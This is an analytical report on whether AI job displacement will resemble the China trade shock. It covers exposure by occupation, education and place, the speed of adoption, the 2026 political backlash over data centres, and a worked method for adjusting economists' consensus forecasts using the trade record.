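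AI can't be counted at the border as imports can, so the think tank used a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. In that study, human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether AI, with extra software if necessary, could at least halve the time each task takes. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this standard. Nobody knows how large the share must be before people lose their jobs, so the think tank tried several cutoffs. About 27 percent of workers are in occupations where at least half the tasks meet the standard, but fewer than 1 percent are in occupations where 90 percent do.

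| | Heavily exposed to China | At least half of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | About 5% | 27% |
| High-school education or less | About 60% | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |

Americans have become more educated since the 1990s, but the gap remains when the think tank compares each group with the workforce of its own time.

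The places exposed to AI differ from those exposed to Chinese imports even more than the people do. The ten commuting zones most exposed to China had 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next 40 had 3.2 times. For AI, the top ten have only about 1.2 times the average. Americans lose roughly 30 million jobs a year to layoffs and closures even outside recessions, and national unemployment stays low because most people find other work. The Economic Innovation Group argues that the few million jobs lost to Chinese imports would have been a small part of this turnover if they had been spread evenly, but the losses were concentrated in towns too small to absorb them.

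However, a ratio to the average can also be low because exposure is high everywhere. Suppose that a zone's exposure is the share of its workers who are heavily exposed, and that the average zone matches the country. In the ten zones most exposed to China, the share would be 5.8 × 5 percent, or 29 percent. In the ten most exposed to AI, it would be 1.2 × 27 percent, or about 32 percent. On the broadest definition, then, the most exposed places would have similar shares in both cases. The rest of the country had little exposure to China but has nearly as much exposure to AI as the top ten zones.

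Job losses could also be more concentrated than exposure to AI. A town with a large call centre may have average exposure but lose far more jobs than other towns if AI replaces call-centre staff before it replaces accountants.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, expects losses to cluster in cities. His index of 784 occupations counts 9.3 million American jobs as vulnerable to AI, according to *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026). Chakravorti says 14 "knowledge-driven" metropolitan areas, including San Jose, Raleigh-Durham, New York and Boston, face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing areas. If he is comparing total jobs, part of that gap reflects New York's size. If he is comparing rates, his finding conflicts with the flat pattern that the Economic Innovation Group found. The two measures also differ, because his is meant to predict lost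 jobs while the think tank's covers any task AI could speed up.

David Autor, who helped name the China shock, thinks AI will not be a repeat of it. Rogelberg (2026), in *The gains will be substantial*, reports his argument that AI will displace people by job function instead of by industry or region. He also says that Chinese competition only hurt American firms, because they could no longer charge their old prices, whereas AI will make many firms more productive. A furniture maker that lost its customers had to close, but a profitable insurer that needs fewer claims clerks can move some of them to other work or wait for them to leave.

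AI forecasters are therefore likely to make a smaller error about place than trade economists did. But a national total can hide losses in one age group or occupation as easily as losses in one town, and the fall in employment among young people in exposed occupations is an early sign of such losses. A forecaster who looks only at differences between places could miss them, as trade economists missed the losses in particular towns.

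### Whether education would protect people

Good evidence from earlier shocks supports the think tank's case for a quick recovery. Among manufacturing workers in industries that faced heavy Chinese competition, the lowest-paid third lost the equivalent of about 1.2 years of their initial earnings over the following 16 years, while the highest-paid third lost essentially nothing. The economist Danny Yagan found that after the 2008 recession, the workers who had earned the most beforehand were the least likely to be out of work in 2015. Educated workers are more willing to move, and more employers can use their skills.

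Places with more educated residents also recovered better. The study's co-author Adam Ozimek says in The New Bazaar's podcast interview *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026) that San Jose and Raleigh were among the places most exposed to Chinese imports and "did just fine". He thinks skilled residents helped by starting new businesses and finding new uses for the workers and buildings that the old ones left behind.

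These averages obscure how many workers without college education are exposed to AI, because the exposed group is so much larger than it was for China. On the broadest definition, 27 percent of all workers are exposed to AI. If 17 percent of them have no education beyond high school, they make up 4.6 percent of all workers (0.17 × 27 percent), compared with about 3 percent who had the same level of education and were heavily exposed to China (0.60 × 5 percent). The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* (2025) lists cashiers, telemarketers and administrative staff among those most at risk. Few of these workers have the savings or contacts that a lawyer has.

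The argument is also weak for young graduates. The Economic Innovation Group notes that the lasting losses from Chinese competition also fell mainly on people who had recently joined their employer or had worked irregularly. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job has a degree but no work record, so the experience of well-paid, established engineers in 1995 is a poor guide to her prospects.

The larger doubt is whether education would protect workers from AI as it did from Chinese competition. Highly paid workers avoided losses mostly by leaving manufacturing for work that Chinese firms could not do. If education helped by making those moves possible, it will help less against AI. An accountant who loses her job might apply for work as a financial analyst, an auditor or a tax adviser, but AI could do much of that work too.

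Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people lose their jobs and all find new ones, and that 30 percent of exposed jobs disappear within five years. If 5 of the 100 take exposed jobs, one or two would lose their jobs again, compared with 18 if 60 take them. Others might avoid the risk by taking lower-paid, less exposed jobs, such as shop work, where they would compete with people who have fewer choices.

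San Jose and Raleigh are on Chakravorti's list of the places most vulnerable to AI. They recovered from Chinese competition because they had plenty of other skilled work, the kind AI now threatens. Workers displaced by AI may not be able to turn to factory jobs either. Huang (2026) warns in *The China Shock in the AI Era* that China's dominance of manufacturing and the rise of AI could strain economies at the same time.

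Jobs exposed to AI don't always disappear. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to read a scan. If lower costs lead hospitals to order twice as many scans, they still need the same number of radiologists. If they order only 50 percent more, they need a quarter fewer. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, points out that the number of practising American radiologists has grown by about 10 percent over the past decade, even though AI has automated parts of their work. Demand for medical imaging was also growing for other reasons, so radiology may not be typical.

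Slok draws the most optimistic lesson from the China shock. He says AI is "following the same playbook" and sees this as good news because national unemployment stayed low after 2001 and inflation-adjusted manufacturing output had grown 50 percent by 2024. He expects AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. He may be right about total jobs, as the economists of 2000 roughly were. But low unemployment did not show that workers in the exposed towns had recovered, because many who lost their jobs there stopped looking for work.

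The exposure measure's age adds to the uncertainty. Its reviewers judged GPT-4-era systems, which could help with short pieces of writing or code, while the public models of late 2026 can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. A new assessment would probably put more than 27 percent of workers above the cutoff. Most of the added workers might be well educated, which would support the think tank's description of who is exposed but leave well-educated workers fewer safe jobs to move to.

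### How fast the losses could come

Chinese competition built up over many years. US imports from China were doubling about every four years before China joined the WTO. According to Rogelberg, China's exports to the world then grew by 30 percent a year from 2001 to 2006, a rate that doubles them in under three years. AI's abilities have grown much faster, with the length of software tasks that models can complete doubling in months. But AI displaces workers only when employers use it to do their jobs.

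Measures of use suggest a slower pace. The Stimson Center cites a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 companies in North America and Europe, in which 42 percent had abandoned most of their AI projects that year, up from 17 percent in 2024. Models have improved since, so this may overstate today's failure rate. Angelo reports that American employers attributed about 49,000 layoffs to AI between January and early May 2026, compared with 55,000 in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 140,000, more than double the 2025 figure but only half a percent of the 30 million jobs Americans lose annually. Employers may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or use it to hire fewer people without announcing anything.

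How quickly an occupation shrinks affects who bears the loss. Suppose an occupation has to shrink by a third, and 3 percent of its workers retire each year. If employers replace none of them, retirement alone achieves the cut in about 13 years. If the cut has to happen within five years, retirement reduces the workforce by only 14 percent, and employers have to lay off people to make up the rest. Even the slower decline hurts young people, because an occupation that replaces nobody has no openings for them.

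The Economic Innovation Group thinks a sudden collapse in employment is unlikely for two reasons. The first is that replacing millions of workers would require many more data centres, which take time to build, and the prices of information-processing equipment were already rising at their fastest rate since 1959. This constraint is real but weaker than it appears. Companies are spending heavily to remove it, and *Is AI the new China Shock?* (Franz, 2026) compares this boom to the capital spending that followed China's entry to the WTO. Improvements in software also let the same chips do more work, and scarce computing power will go first to the uses that save employers the most money, which may include replacing expensive staff.

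The Federal Reserve could also respond better to a broad shock from AI than to local losses from trade. An interest-rate cut affects the whole country, so it could do little for one furniture town while the rest of the economy was healthy. If AI reduced spending everywhere, the Fed could cut rates without overheating other regions. But lower rates work mainly by encouraging people to borrow for things like houses and cars, which creates jobs for builders more readily than for paralegals. They raise total spending without making any particular person's skills valuable again. And if AI is the cheapest way to meet the extra demand, some of the spending will go to computing power instead of labour.

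*China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson 2026) reports that many economists in China fear a spiral that would be hard to stop this way. Displaced workers would spend less, and firms with falling sales would then try harder to cut costs by replacing more workers. China is unusually vulnerable because its consumers were already spending little. The United States has stronger demand, and the Economic Innovation Group expects AI-driven growth to support it. Growth would help most if the profits reached people who would spend them.

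The think tank concedes that a shock that overturned the labour market overnight would have no precedent, and that comparing it with the China shock would be pointless. Its reassurance therefore applies only if AI spreads gradually.

Trade economists underestimated how fast imports would grow and overestimated how fast people would recover from the losses. Forecasts about AI could repeat both errors. If AI spreads slowly, the workers exposed to it should on average do better than factory workers did. If it spreads through most office occupations within a few years, the evidence that educated workers recover quickly will no longer apply, because it comes from shocks that left most educated workers' jobs unaffected.

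### The backlash came before the losses

Most of the political damage from trade came after people had lost their jobs, but the public turned hostile to AI while layoffs were still near record lows. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one, from the Pew Research Center, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Huang notes that the share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021. In another poll, in October 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

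Fear of losing one's own job is harder to measure. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Yet a poll of registered voters by The Center Square (2026) found about 70 percent at least "somewhat concerned" that AI could replace them at work. The mild wording of "somewhat concerned" probably explains much of the gap. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a survey of over 7,300 adults in which people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs, which suggests that many Americans already doubt they will share in the gains.

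Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping them. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Political groups tied to the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The largest network, which wants light regulation, spent more on a South Carolina race than on any other competitive race, but the Democrat beat the Republican it backed, whom she had called "Data Center Darline".

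Little of this was directly about jobs. The concerns behind the ballot measures included electricity bills, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, found advertisements about data centres or these companies in 136 races, most often linking the centres or companies to living costs or corruption (*The AI Election*, 2026). Its search terms did not include jobs, so its count could easily miss advertisements about layoffs. One Senate candidate in Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, did call AI the most important issue and tied it to jobs (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*).

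Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) interprets the local disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI, including its effect on jobs. That is plausible, since voters can block a building but not software. But people also object to power lines and warehouses, so the votes alone can't show how much of the opposition is about jobs.

It is also unclear how many votes AI moved between the parties. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Most Republicans opposed having one nearby and still voted Republican. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) describes a poll in which about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the top issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. As late as April,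 51 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent thought Republicans would, which Fox News (2026) called no clear advantage.

The proposals that followed mostly concern buildings and companies. In Texas, the incoming governor had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could restrict them, and the incoming senator wants to end a state tax exemption that could cost $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). At the federal level, El-Sayed proposed a cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. The House, by contrast, had voted in May 2025 to block state and local AI rules for ten years, but the measure did not become law. None of these ideas would compensate a displaced worker, and a moratorium in Texas would not stop a Dallas law firm from using AI that runs in another state.

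On 23 October 2026, China's State Council urged local officials to be careful about how widely and how quickly labour-intensive industries adopt AI, Farquharson reports. He says such a clear call to slow adoption is new, although the government still wants AI to spread widely and is counting on retraining to ease the transition. Some Chinese social media users complain that the new data-labelling jobs pay badly and that employers don't value the training certificates.

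That experience is a warning for the Stimson Center, which draws a more political lesson from trade than Slok does. It wants the US to retrain workers before the losses arrive and to share the gains from AI, because it expects displaced workers to strengthen populism otherwise. Acting early would avoid one of the failures of trade policy. But early retraining, unlike sharing the gains directly, requires someone to guess which jobs will last, and that is harder when AI is improving quickly.

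Research on industrial robots supports the Stimson Center's concern about populism. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found more support for Trump in 2016 in parts of the US more exposed to robots, after accounting for trade. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) compared individuals in 13 western European countries and found that those more vulnerable to robots were more likely to support the radical right. They also found signs of economic distress and political dissatisfaction when they compared individuals, but not when they compared regions. Regional comparisons could likewise miss a strong reaction to AI.

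Robots mainly threatened factory workers, however, and educated workers have so far tended to gain from new technology. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll (2022) followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and found that computers benefited those with middle or high levels of education, who also became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. If AI harms the same people, their turnout and their support for the governing party could fall.

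Chakravorti expects displaced professionals to be more effective activists than factory workers were, because they write well and "know their congressman's phone number". GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* also reports predictions that displaced professionals will become a pivotal group. Both are guesses. Many of the cities on Chakravorti's list vote so heavily Democratic that a shift there would matter more in primaries than in presidential elections. Employers may also oppose what these workers ask for. A furniture company and its workers could both ask Washington for protection from Chinese imports, but a company that profits from AI has reason to oppose limits on its use.

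Forecasters would now find it hard to overlook voters, who were left out of the trade models. Trade restrictions came after most of the workers' losses, so they reduced the gains without preventing the harm. Limits on AI may come before most of the losses, in which case they could reduce both the gains and the harm. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the limits slow the uses of AI that displace people or only the construction of data centres.

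## How to discount a consensus forecast about AI

Economists were roughly right about trade's small national effects but wrong about how long workers would suffer, and they mostly left out the effects on towns and voters. It therefore makes more sense to discount each part of their AI forecasts separately than to disbelieve the forecasts entirely, which would throw away useful information. A reader can do this by moving a central estimate, widening a range or adding something the forecaster omitted.

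A good forecast to practise on comes from the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed, who expect about 10 million jobs to be lost to AI by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. That is about 6 percent of the 170.0 million jobs that the US had in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026). It is nearly twice the 5.2 million jobs that the bureau expects the economy to add by 2034.

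### Correcting a forecast with other forecasts

A builder who plans a project step by step usually underestimates how long it will take, because no single strike, storm or late delivery is likely. But so many things could go wrong that one of them usually does. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, recommended asking instead how long similar projects have taken. These similar projects are called a reference class.

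They did not want forecasters to replace their own judgment with the average of the class. Suppose a publisher reads a manuscript and expects it to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. If her past guesses had nothing to do with sales, she should predict 4,000 for every book. If they had always been perfect, she should stick to 12,000. Suppose that when she compares two manuscripts, she picks the better seller 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn this into a rough measure of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and move her guess accordingly:

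4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that even when two new technologies have nothing in common, a forecaster can compare the percentages by which they went over budget, because planners tend to make the same mistakes whatever they are planning. In the same way, the trade record is useful here as a record of economists' errors, even if AI turns out to affect the economy quite differently from imports such as Chinese furniture.

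Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. The version below is cruder than theirs because they had in mind classes with many members, and the class used here has only two, NAFTA and China.

### How much two cases can prove

Two failures are weak evidence of how often economists fail. If they made a serious mistake about workers' recovery in only 22 percent of their big forecasts, they would still make it in two forecasts in a row about 5 percent of the time. So the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 100 percent.

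Economists used the same kind of model to forecast the effects of NAFTA and of trade with China, and both times they assumed that displaced workers would move to new jobs easily. If that assumption was wrong for NAFTA, it was very likely to be wrong for China too, so the second case adds little evidence. It is safer to count the two as one case.

Insurers have a similar problem with a new customer. One year without an accident says something about a driver, but not enough to ignore what the insurer knows about other drivers. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter from an actuarial textbook, gives the usual solution, which is to weight the driver's own record by n/(n + k), where n is the number of observations. Adapted to forecasts, the rule is:

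correction to apply = n/(n + k) × correction that the record suggests

Here n is the number of independent cases, and k measures caution as the number of cases a person would want to see before moving halfway from the original forecast to the record. With one case, the record gets a weight of one half if k = 1 and one fifth if k = 4. Even if NAFTA and China were fully independent cases, those weights would rise only to two thirds and one third.

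Insurers can estimate k from the claims of thousands of customers, although the textbook says they sometimes choose it by judgment. With only two trade agreements to go on, judgment is the only option. One reason to choose a high k is that economists now know what happened after 2000. The economists in the AI survey often mentioned retraining and movement between jobs when they explained their forecasts of labour force participation, so some may already have allowed for slow adjustment.

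### Adjusting the 10 million

The national total needs the least correction, and its central forecast can stay as it is. Economists expected trade with China to have little effect on the number of American jobs, and later estimates range from no net loss to a loss of about 2.4 million. If the true loss was a million, or about 0.7 percent of employment at the time, the same percentage error on 170 million jobs would be 1.2 million. After weighting, the forecast of 10 million rises to 10.2 million with k = 4 or 10.6 million with k = 1. Both corrections are smaller than the change Karger and colleagues made when they rounded their own result down from 11 million to 10 million.

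Trade forecasters usually gave no range. That is a reason to insist on one for AI forecasts, but it doesn't show how wide the range should be. Institutions with long records can estimate the width from their past errors. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve compares its uncertainty with the average errors that forecasters made over the previous twenty years. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) also uses past errors to build ranges for energy projections. Forecasters of advanced AI don't have twenty years of errors from which to estimate a range.

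The next best evidence is how far economists' ranges have fallen short on other subjects. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the uncertainty professional forecasters stated between 1982 and 2022 with their later errors. For growth and inflation one to two years ahead, their squared errors were two to four times as large as their stated uncertainty implied. Because the width of a range scales with the square root of the squared error, their ranges should have been about 1.4 to 2 times as wide.

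The typical economist in the AI survey gave an 80 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, between 45.5 and 61 percent of adults would be in the labour force in 2050. In the slow scenario, the economists expected 59.2 percent. With 270 million adults, the range runs from 37 million fewer people in the labour force than in the slow scenario to 5 million more. The table shows the effect of moving each end of the range further from the central forecast of 55 percent.

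| | Labour force participation in 2050 | Workers, compared with slow AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Range as stated | 45.5% to 61% | 37 million fewer to 5 million more |
| 1.4 times as wide | 41.7% to 63.4% | 47 million fewer to 11 million more |
| Twice as wide | 36% to 67% | 63 million fewer to 21 million more |

These ranges are rough. The New York Fed's estimates have large margins of error, particularly for inflation, and they cover forecasts up to two years ahead rather than 24. The forecasters were too cautious about the next few quarters and became overconfident only further ahead, which suggests that a factor of 2 may be too low for 2050. But even this range is so wide that "10 million" on its own gives a false impression of what economists believe. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers to include their disagreements with one another, they found about a one in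 seven chance that participation would fall below 45 percent.

Asking experts to be more humble does little to improve their ranges. Kahneman and Tversky report that the correct answer typically fell outside more than a quarter of the ranges people were 98 percent sure of, and that telling people about this did little to help. They also suspected that the public would trust a conclusion more if three out of three experts supported it than if ten out of twelve did. For the same reason, the public would probably put too much trust in an open letter with 149 signatures and no dissent.

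Duration is where the trade record supports the largest change to the centre of a forecast. If a displaced worker loses the same amount every year for T years, and the interest rate is r, the value today of the whole loss is:

yearly loss × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

Going by the evidence on American states, economists of the 1990s would have expected recovery to take at least about 5 years. This report assumes that it took 15 years after the China shock, since employment rates in exposed places were still low in 2019. At an interest rate of 3 percent, a loss that lasts 5 years costs 4.6 times the yearly amount. One that lasts 15 years costs 12.1 times the yearly amount, which is 2.6 times as much as the 5-year loss. The record thus suggests adding 10 years to a forecast of recovery time. Setting k = 4 reduces the correction to 2 years, and k = 1 reduces it to 5.

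Another assumption is that each person loses $20,000 a year, which allows for some who retire willingly and others who find worse-paid work. A five-year loss is then worth about $93,000 a person, a seven-year loss $126,000 and a ten-year loss $173,000.

Increasing the 10 million as well would be a mistake, because that figure counts the people missing from the labour force in one year and so already depends on how long they stay out. It could consist of 2 million new people a year who each stay out for 5 years, or 667,000 a year who each stay out for 15. The survey didn't include a question about duration, so a forecast of 10 million is no evidence of whether the economists expect a quick or slow recovery.

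The trade record supports adding a breakdown by place to a national forecast of losses. If losses are proportional to exposure, a national loss of 2 percent becomes 11.6 percent in a place with 5.8 times the average exposure, as in the places that Chinese imports hit hardest. It becomes 2.4 percent in a place with 1.2 times the average exposure, like those most exposed to AI. If the national loss were ten million jobs, or 5.9 percent, the same places would lose 34 percent and 7.1 percent. A 34 percent loss would be a catastrophe for a town, but nothing in the current measures of AI exposure suggests one.

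Losses from AI are more likely to be concentrated by occupation. About 27 percent of workers are in occupations where AI could speed up at least half the tasks. If all 10 million job losses fell on these workers, about 22 percent of them would lose their jobs. That is an upper limit, because exposure is a poor predictor of who loses work. An older measure of automation risk had a correlation of only 0.26 with later job losses. If the new measure is no better, then under Kahneman and Tversky's rule, the estimate should move only about a quarter of the way from the national average of 5.9 percent to 22 percent, which gives about 10 percent.

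Reversal was missing from the trade models altogether. A simple way to include it is:

expected gain = G − p × R

G is the gain if the policy lasts, p is the chance that voters or governments reverse it, and R is the net cost if they do. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy would produce $54.7 trillion in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with $43.7 trillion in the economists' overall forecast, so G is $11 trillion a year. If a reversal would destroy half of that gain, R is $5.5 trillion a year. Ignoring reversal amounts to setting p at zero. If the tariffs on China count as a reversal and NAFTA's replacement by a similar agreement does not, one of the two trade policies was largely reversed, which suggests a p of 50 percent. The weights reduce this to 10 or 25 percent.

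| | Unadjusted | k = 4 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost if AI progress is rapid | 10 million | 10.2 million | 10.6 million |
| Years each loss lasts | 5 (assumed) | 7 | 10 |
| Value today of 10 million people's losses | $0.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Chance of reversal | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Expected extra output in 2050 | $11.0 trillion | $10.5 trillion | $9.6 trillion |

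R is the least certain number here. Unlike the tariffs on China, a limit on AI could come early enough to prevent some of the losses, which would make R smaller. R could be negative if the limit prevented more harm than it caused. Some economists in the survey said unrest could slow growth in the rapid scenario, so their forecast may already include part of this correction.

Subtracting the $1.7 trillion from the $9.6 trillion would also be wrong, because one is a total over many years and the other is output in a single year. The national gain is still large after the adjustment. The cost to the people who lose changes most, nearly doubling with k = 1.

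### The cases that everyone remembers

NAFTA and China's entry to the WTO get so much attention because the results disappointed people. If economists had made 50 major forecasts, of which 45 were right and five failed badly, a study of two of the failures would make them look unreliable. Kahneman and Tversky saw the same danger when experts judge how predictable something is, because people mostly recall surprises and other memorable cases.

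This is a serious objection to any claim about how often economists are wrong, but a much weaker one to claims about how they went wrong. Air crash investigators can't learn how safe flying is by studying only flights that crashed. But if they find a cracked bolt, it is sensible to check the same bolt on other aircraft.

The survey of AI forecasts did not cover where losses would fall or how long displaced people would be out of work. Those gaps exist even if NAFTA was an atypical forecast, so that objection hardly affects the case for breaking the losses down by occupation, age and place.

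The objection does weaken the corrections for duration and reversal, which take their size from the trade record. Someone who thinks the cases were chosen for their failures should use a higher k. With k = 9, the weight is a tenth, the assumed duration rises from 5 years to 6, and the chance of reversal is 5 percent. It would be better to choose the class of cases before looking at the results, for example every trade agreement that the U.S. International Trade Commission has assessed, and score all of them.

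### Earlier fears of automation

People have also forecast too much harm from machines. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose 26 members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about computers and automation that March. The committee wrote that an economy of automatic machines would need less and less human labour, and that "a permanent impoverished and jobless class" was already forming.

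The committee had figures to support this. Unemployment had been at or above 5.5 percent throughout the decade. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, it attributed only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts. The committee foresaw no significant growth in private jobs in the coming years if automation, which was just reaching service industries, worked as well there as many expected.

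Unemployment then fell to 3.5 percent in the late 1960s and people lost interest in the subject, according to a later Bureau of Labor Statistics article. The memorandum quotes the Secretary of Labor on an economy of 69 million jobs. By 2024 there were about two and a half times as many jobs.

The committee had mistaken a few years of slow hiring for a permanent change. But it rightly warned that the unemployment rate was misleading because it leaves out people who give up looking for work, as happened in many towns after the China shock.

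In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They were estimating which jobs machines could technically do, over an unspecified number of years. This became the best-known forecast of the next wave of automation, though it was probably never meant as a forecast. Frey said in the Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work* that the study "wasn't even a prediction", in reply to the many readers who took it to mean that nearly half of all jobs would soon disappear.

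The 47 percent forecast was useless for predicting total job losses, but slightly better than nothing for ranking occupations by risk. The correlation of 0.26 comes from ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), which also reports that insurance underwriters, rated among the most at risk, had 16.4 percent more jobs by the end of 2021, while recreational therapists, rated the safest of all, had 8.9 percent fewer. ITIF is an advocacy group that favours new technology and picked striking examples, but others have found much the same. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* covers 21 countries over about a decade. Employment grew in all of them, but by 6 percent in high-risk jobs compared with 18 percent in low-risk ones.

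The newest check, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), followed American occupations from 2019 to 2024. Occupations with high or moderate automation risk scores from Frey and Osborne again did worse than those with low scores. But employment and wages grew in the occupations where people could make most use of generative AI, judging by their use of Microsoft's Copilot. The data end before AI could do a day's work on its own, so they are a better test of AI as an assistant than as a replacement.

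These failures would be a reason to reduce the forecast of 10 million if earlier machines are the right reference class. The average lasting loss of jobs nationwide in that class is close to zero, so Kahneman and Tversky's rule would move the forecast towards zero. With a predictability of 0.6, as for the publisher, it would fall to 6 million. That would be reasonable for a forecast about AI in general. It is harder to justify for the rapid scenario, in which AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, because no machine in the reference class could do that. Workers displaced by computers, for example, could move to jobs that computers couldn't do.

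The 1964 committee made its failed forecast in opposition to most economists of its time, much as Perot did in 1993, so the two records do not conflict. Critics overestimated the total number of jobs lost, which is a reason not to raise the 10 million by much. The consensus underestimated the harm to the people who lost those jobs.

### Gains that forecasters may also have missed

Economists' largest numerical error in the trade forecasts was to underestimate how much trade there would be, and so how much gain would come from it. Using the record only to raise estimates of the losses from AI is therefore selective.

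Economists may be underestimating AI in the same way. Karger and colleagues compare economists' forecasts with the late 1990s, when information technology arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it). The economists' overall forecast implies that AI's boost will be only about half that size by 2030. But their forecast for GDP growth is already higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues looked at for the same years.

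This error is best corrected by adjusting the probability of each scenario. The economists gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. At that probability, the 10 million jobs lost under rapid progress add 1.4 million to the overall expected loss. At 28 percent, they would add 2.8 million, a much bigger change than the trade record justifies making to the 10 million estimate itself. The extra output would also count for twice as much. But the trade record is very weak evidence of how likely rapid AI progress is, and measurements of AI's abilities are far better evidence.

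However, gains and losses do not always grow at the same rate. Suppose that after ten years AI lets firms do the work of an occupation with 30 percent fewer people, and that 3 percent of its workers retire each year. If firms replace none of them, retirement shrinks the occupation by 26 percent, and firms have to lay off only another 4 percent of the original workforce. If AI is more powerful and the cut is 40 percent, the savings rise by a third, but layoffs rise to 14 percent, nearly four times as many. A forecaster who underestimates the speed of change will underestimate the gain, and is likely to underestimate the layoffs by a larger proportion.

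### Signs that the errors are recurring

If economists are underestimating the overall change, the national figures should start to diverge from the forecast before 2030. In the overall forecast, total factor productivity grows by 1.2 percent a year and 61 percent of adults are in the labour force by 2030. In the rapid scenario, productivity grows by about 2 percent a year and participation is about 59 percent. Participation has not been below 60 percent in any month since the 1970s. An ageing population also lowers participation, so a fall among people aged 25 to 54 would be stronger evidence of AI's effect.

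Economists' 80 percent ranges are easy to score once the forecast dates arrive. If the ranges are well calibrated, about one outcome in five should fall outside them. A single recession could push growth, employment and income out of range together, so a fair test needs forecasts for several years, not just several questions about 2030.

Concentrated losses show up in employment by occupation, not in the national unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support to lose about 762,000 jobs between 2024 and 2034, a fall of 3.9 percent, or around 0.4 percent a year. If these jobs fell by 2 percent a year while total employment kept growing, losses would be concentrating in one group much faster than the Bureau expected. Statistics for workers under 25 in the same occupations might show this sooner, because firms can stop hiring long before they lay anyone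 off.

To find out how long losses last, researchers have to follow individual workers rather than occupations or cities. Employment in an occupation can recover through the hiring of new graduates even if the displaced workers don't recover, just as employment in many places hit by Chinese imports recovered when newcomers took jobs there. Researchers should measure what share of the workers displaced in, say, 2027, including those who have stopped looking for work, are earning their old pay again by 2030 and 2032. If most are doing so within three years, the corrections for duration above are too large.

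A reversal could do damage before any law passes, just as the mere threat of higher tariffs held back trade with China until 2000. Laws restricting how employers use AI would be a stronger sign of a reversal than votes against data centres, and so would companies postponing investment because they expect such laws. If Congress is still spending a few dollars per American on displaced workers when layoffs begin to rise, the chance of a reversal is probably nearer 25 percent than 10.
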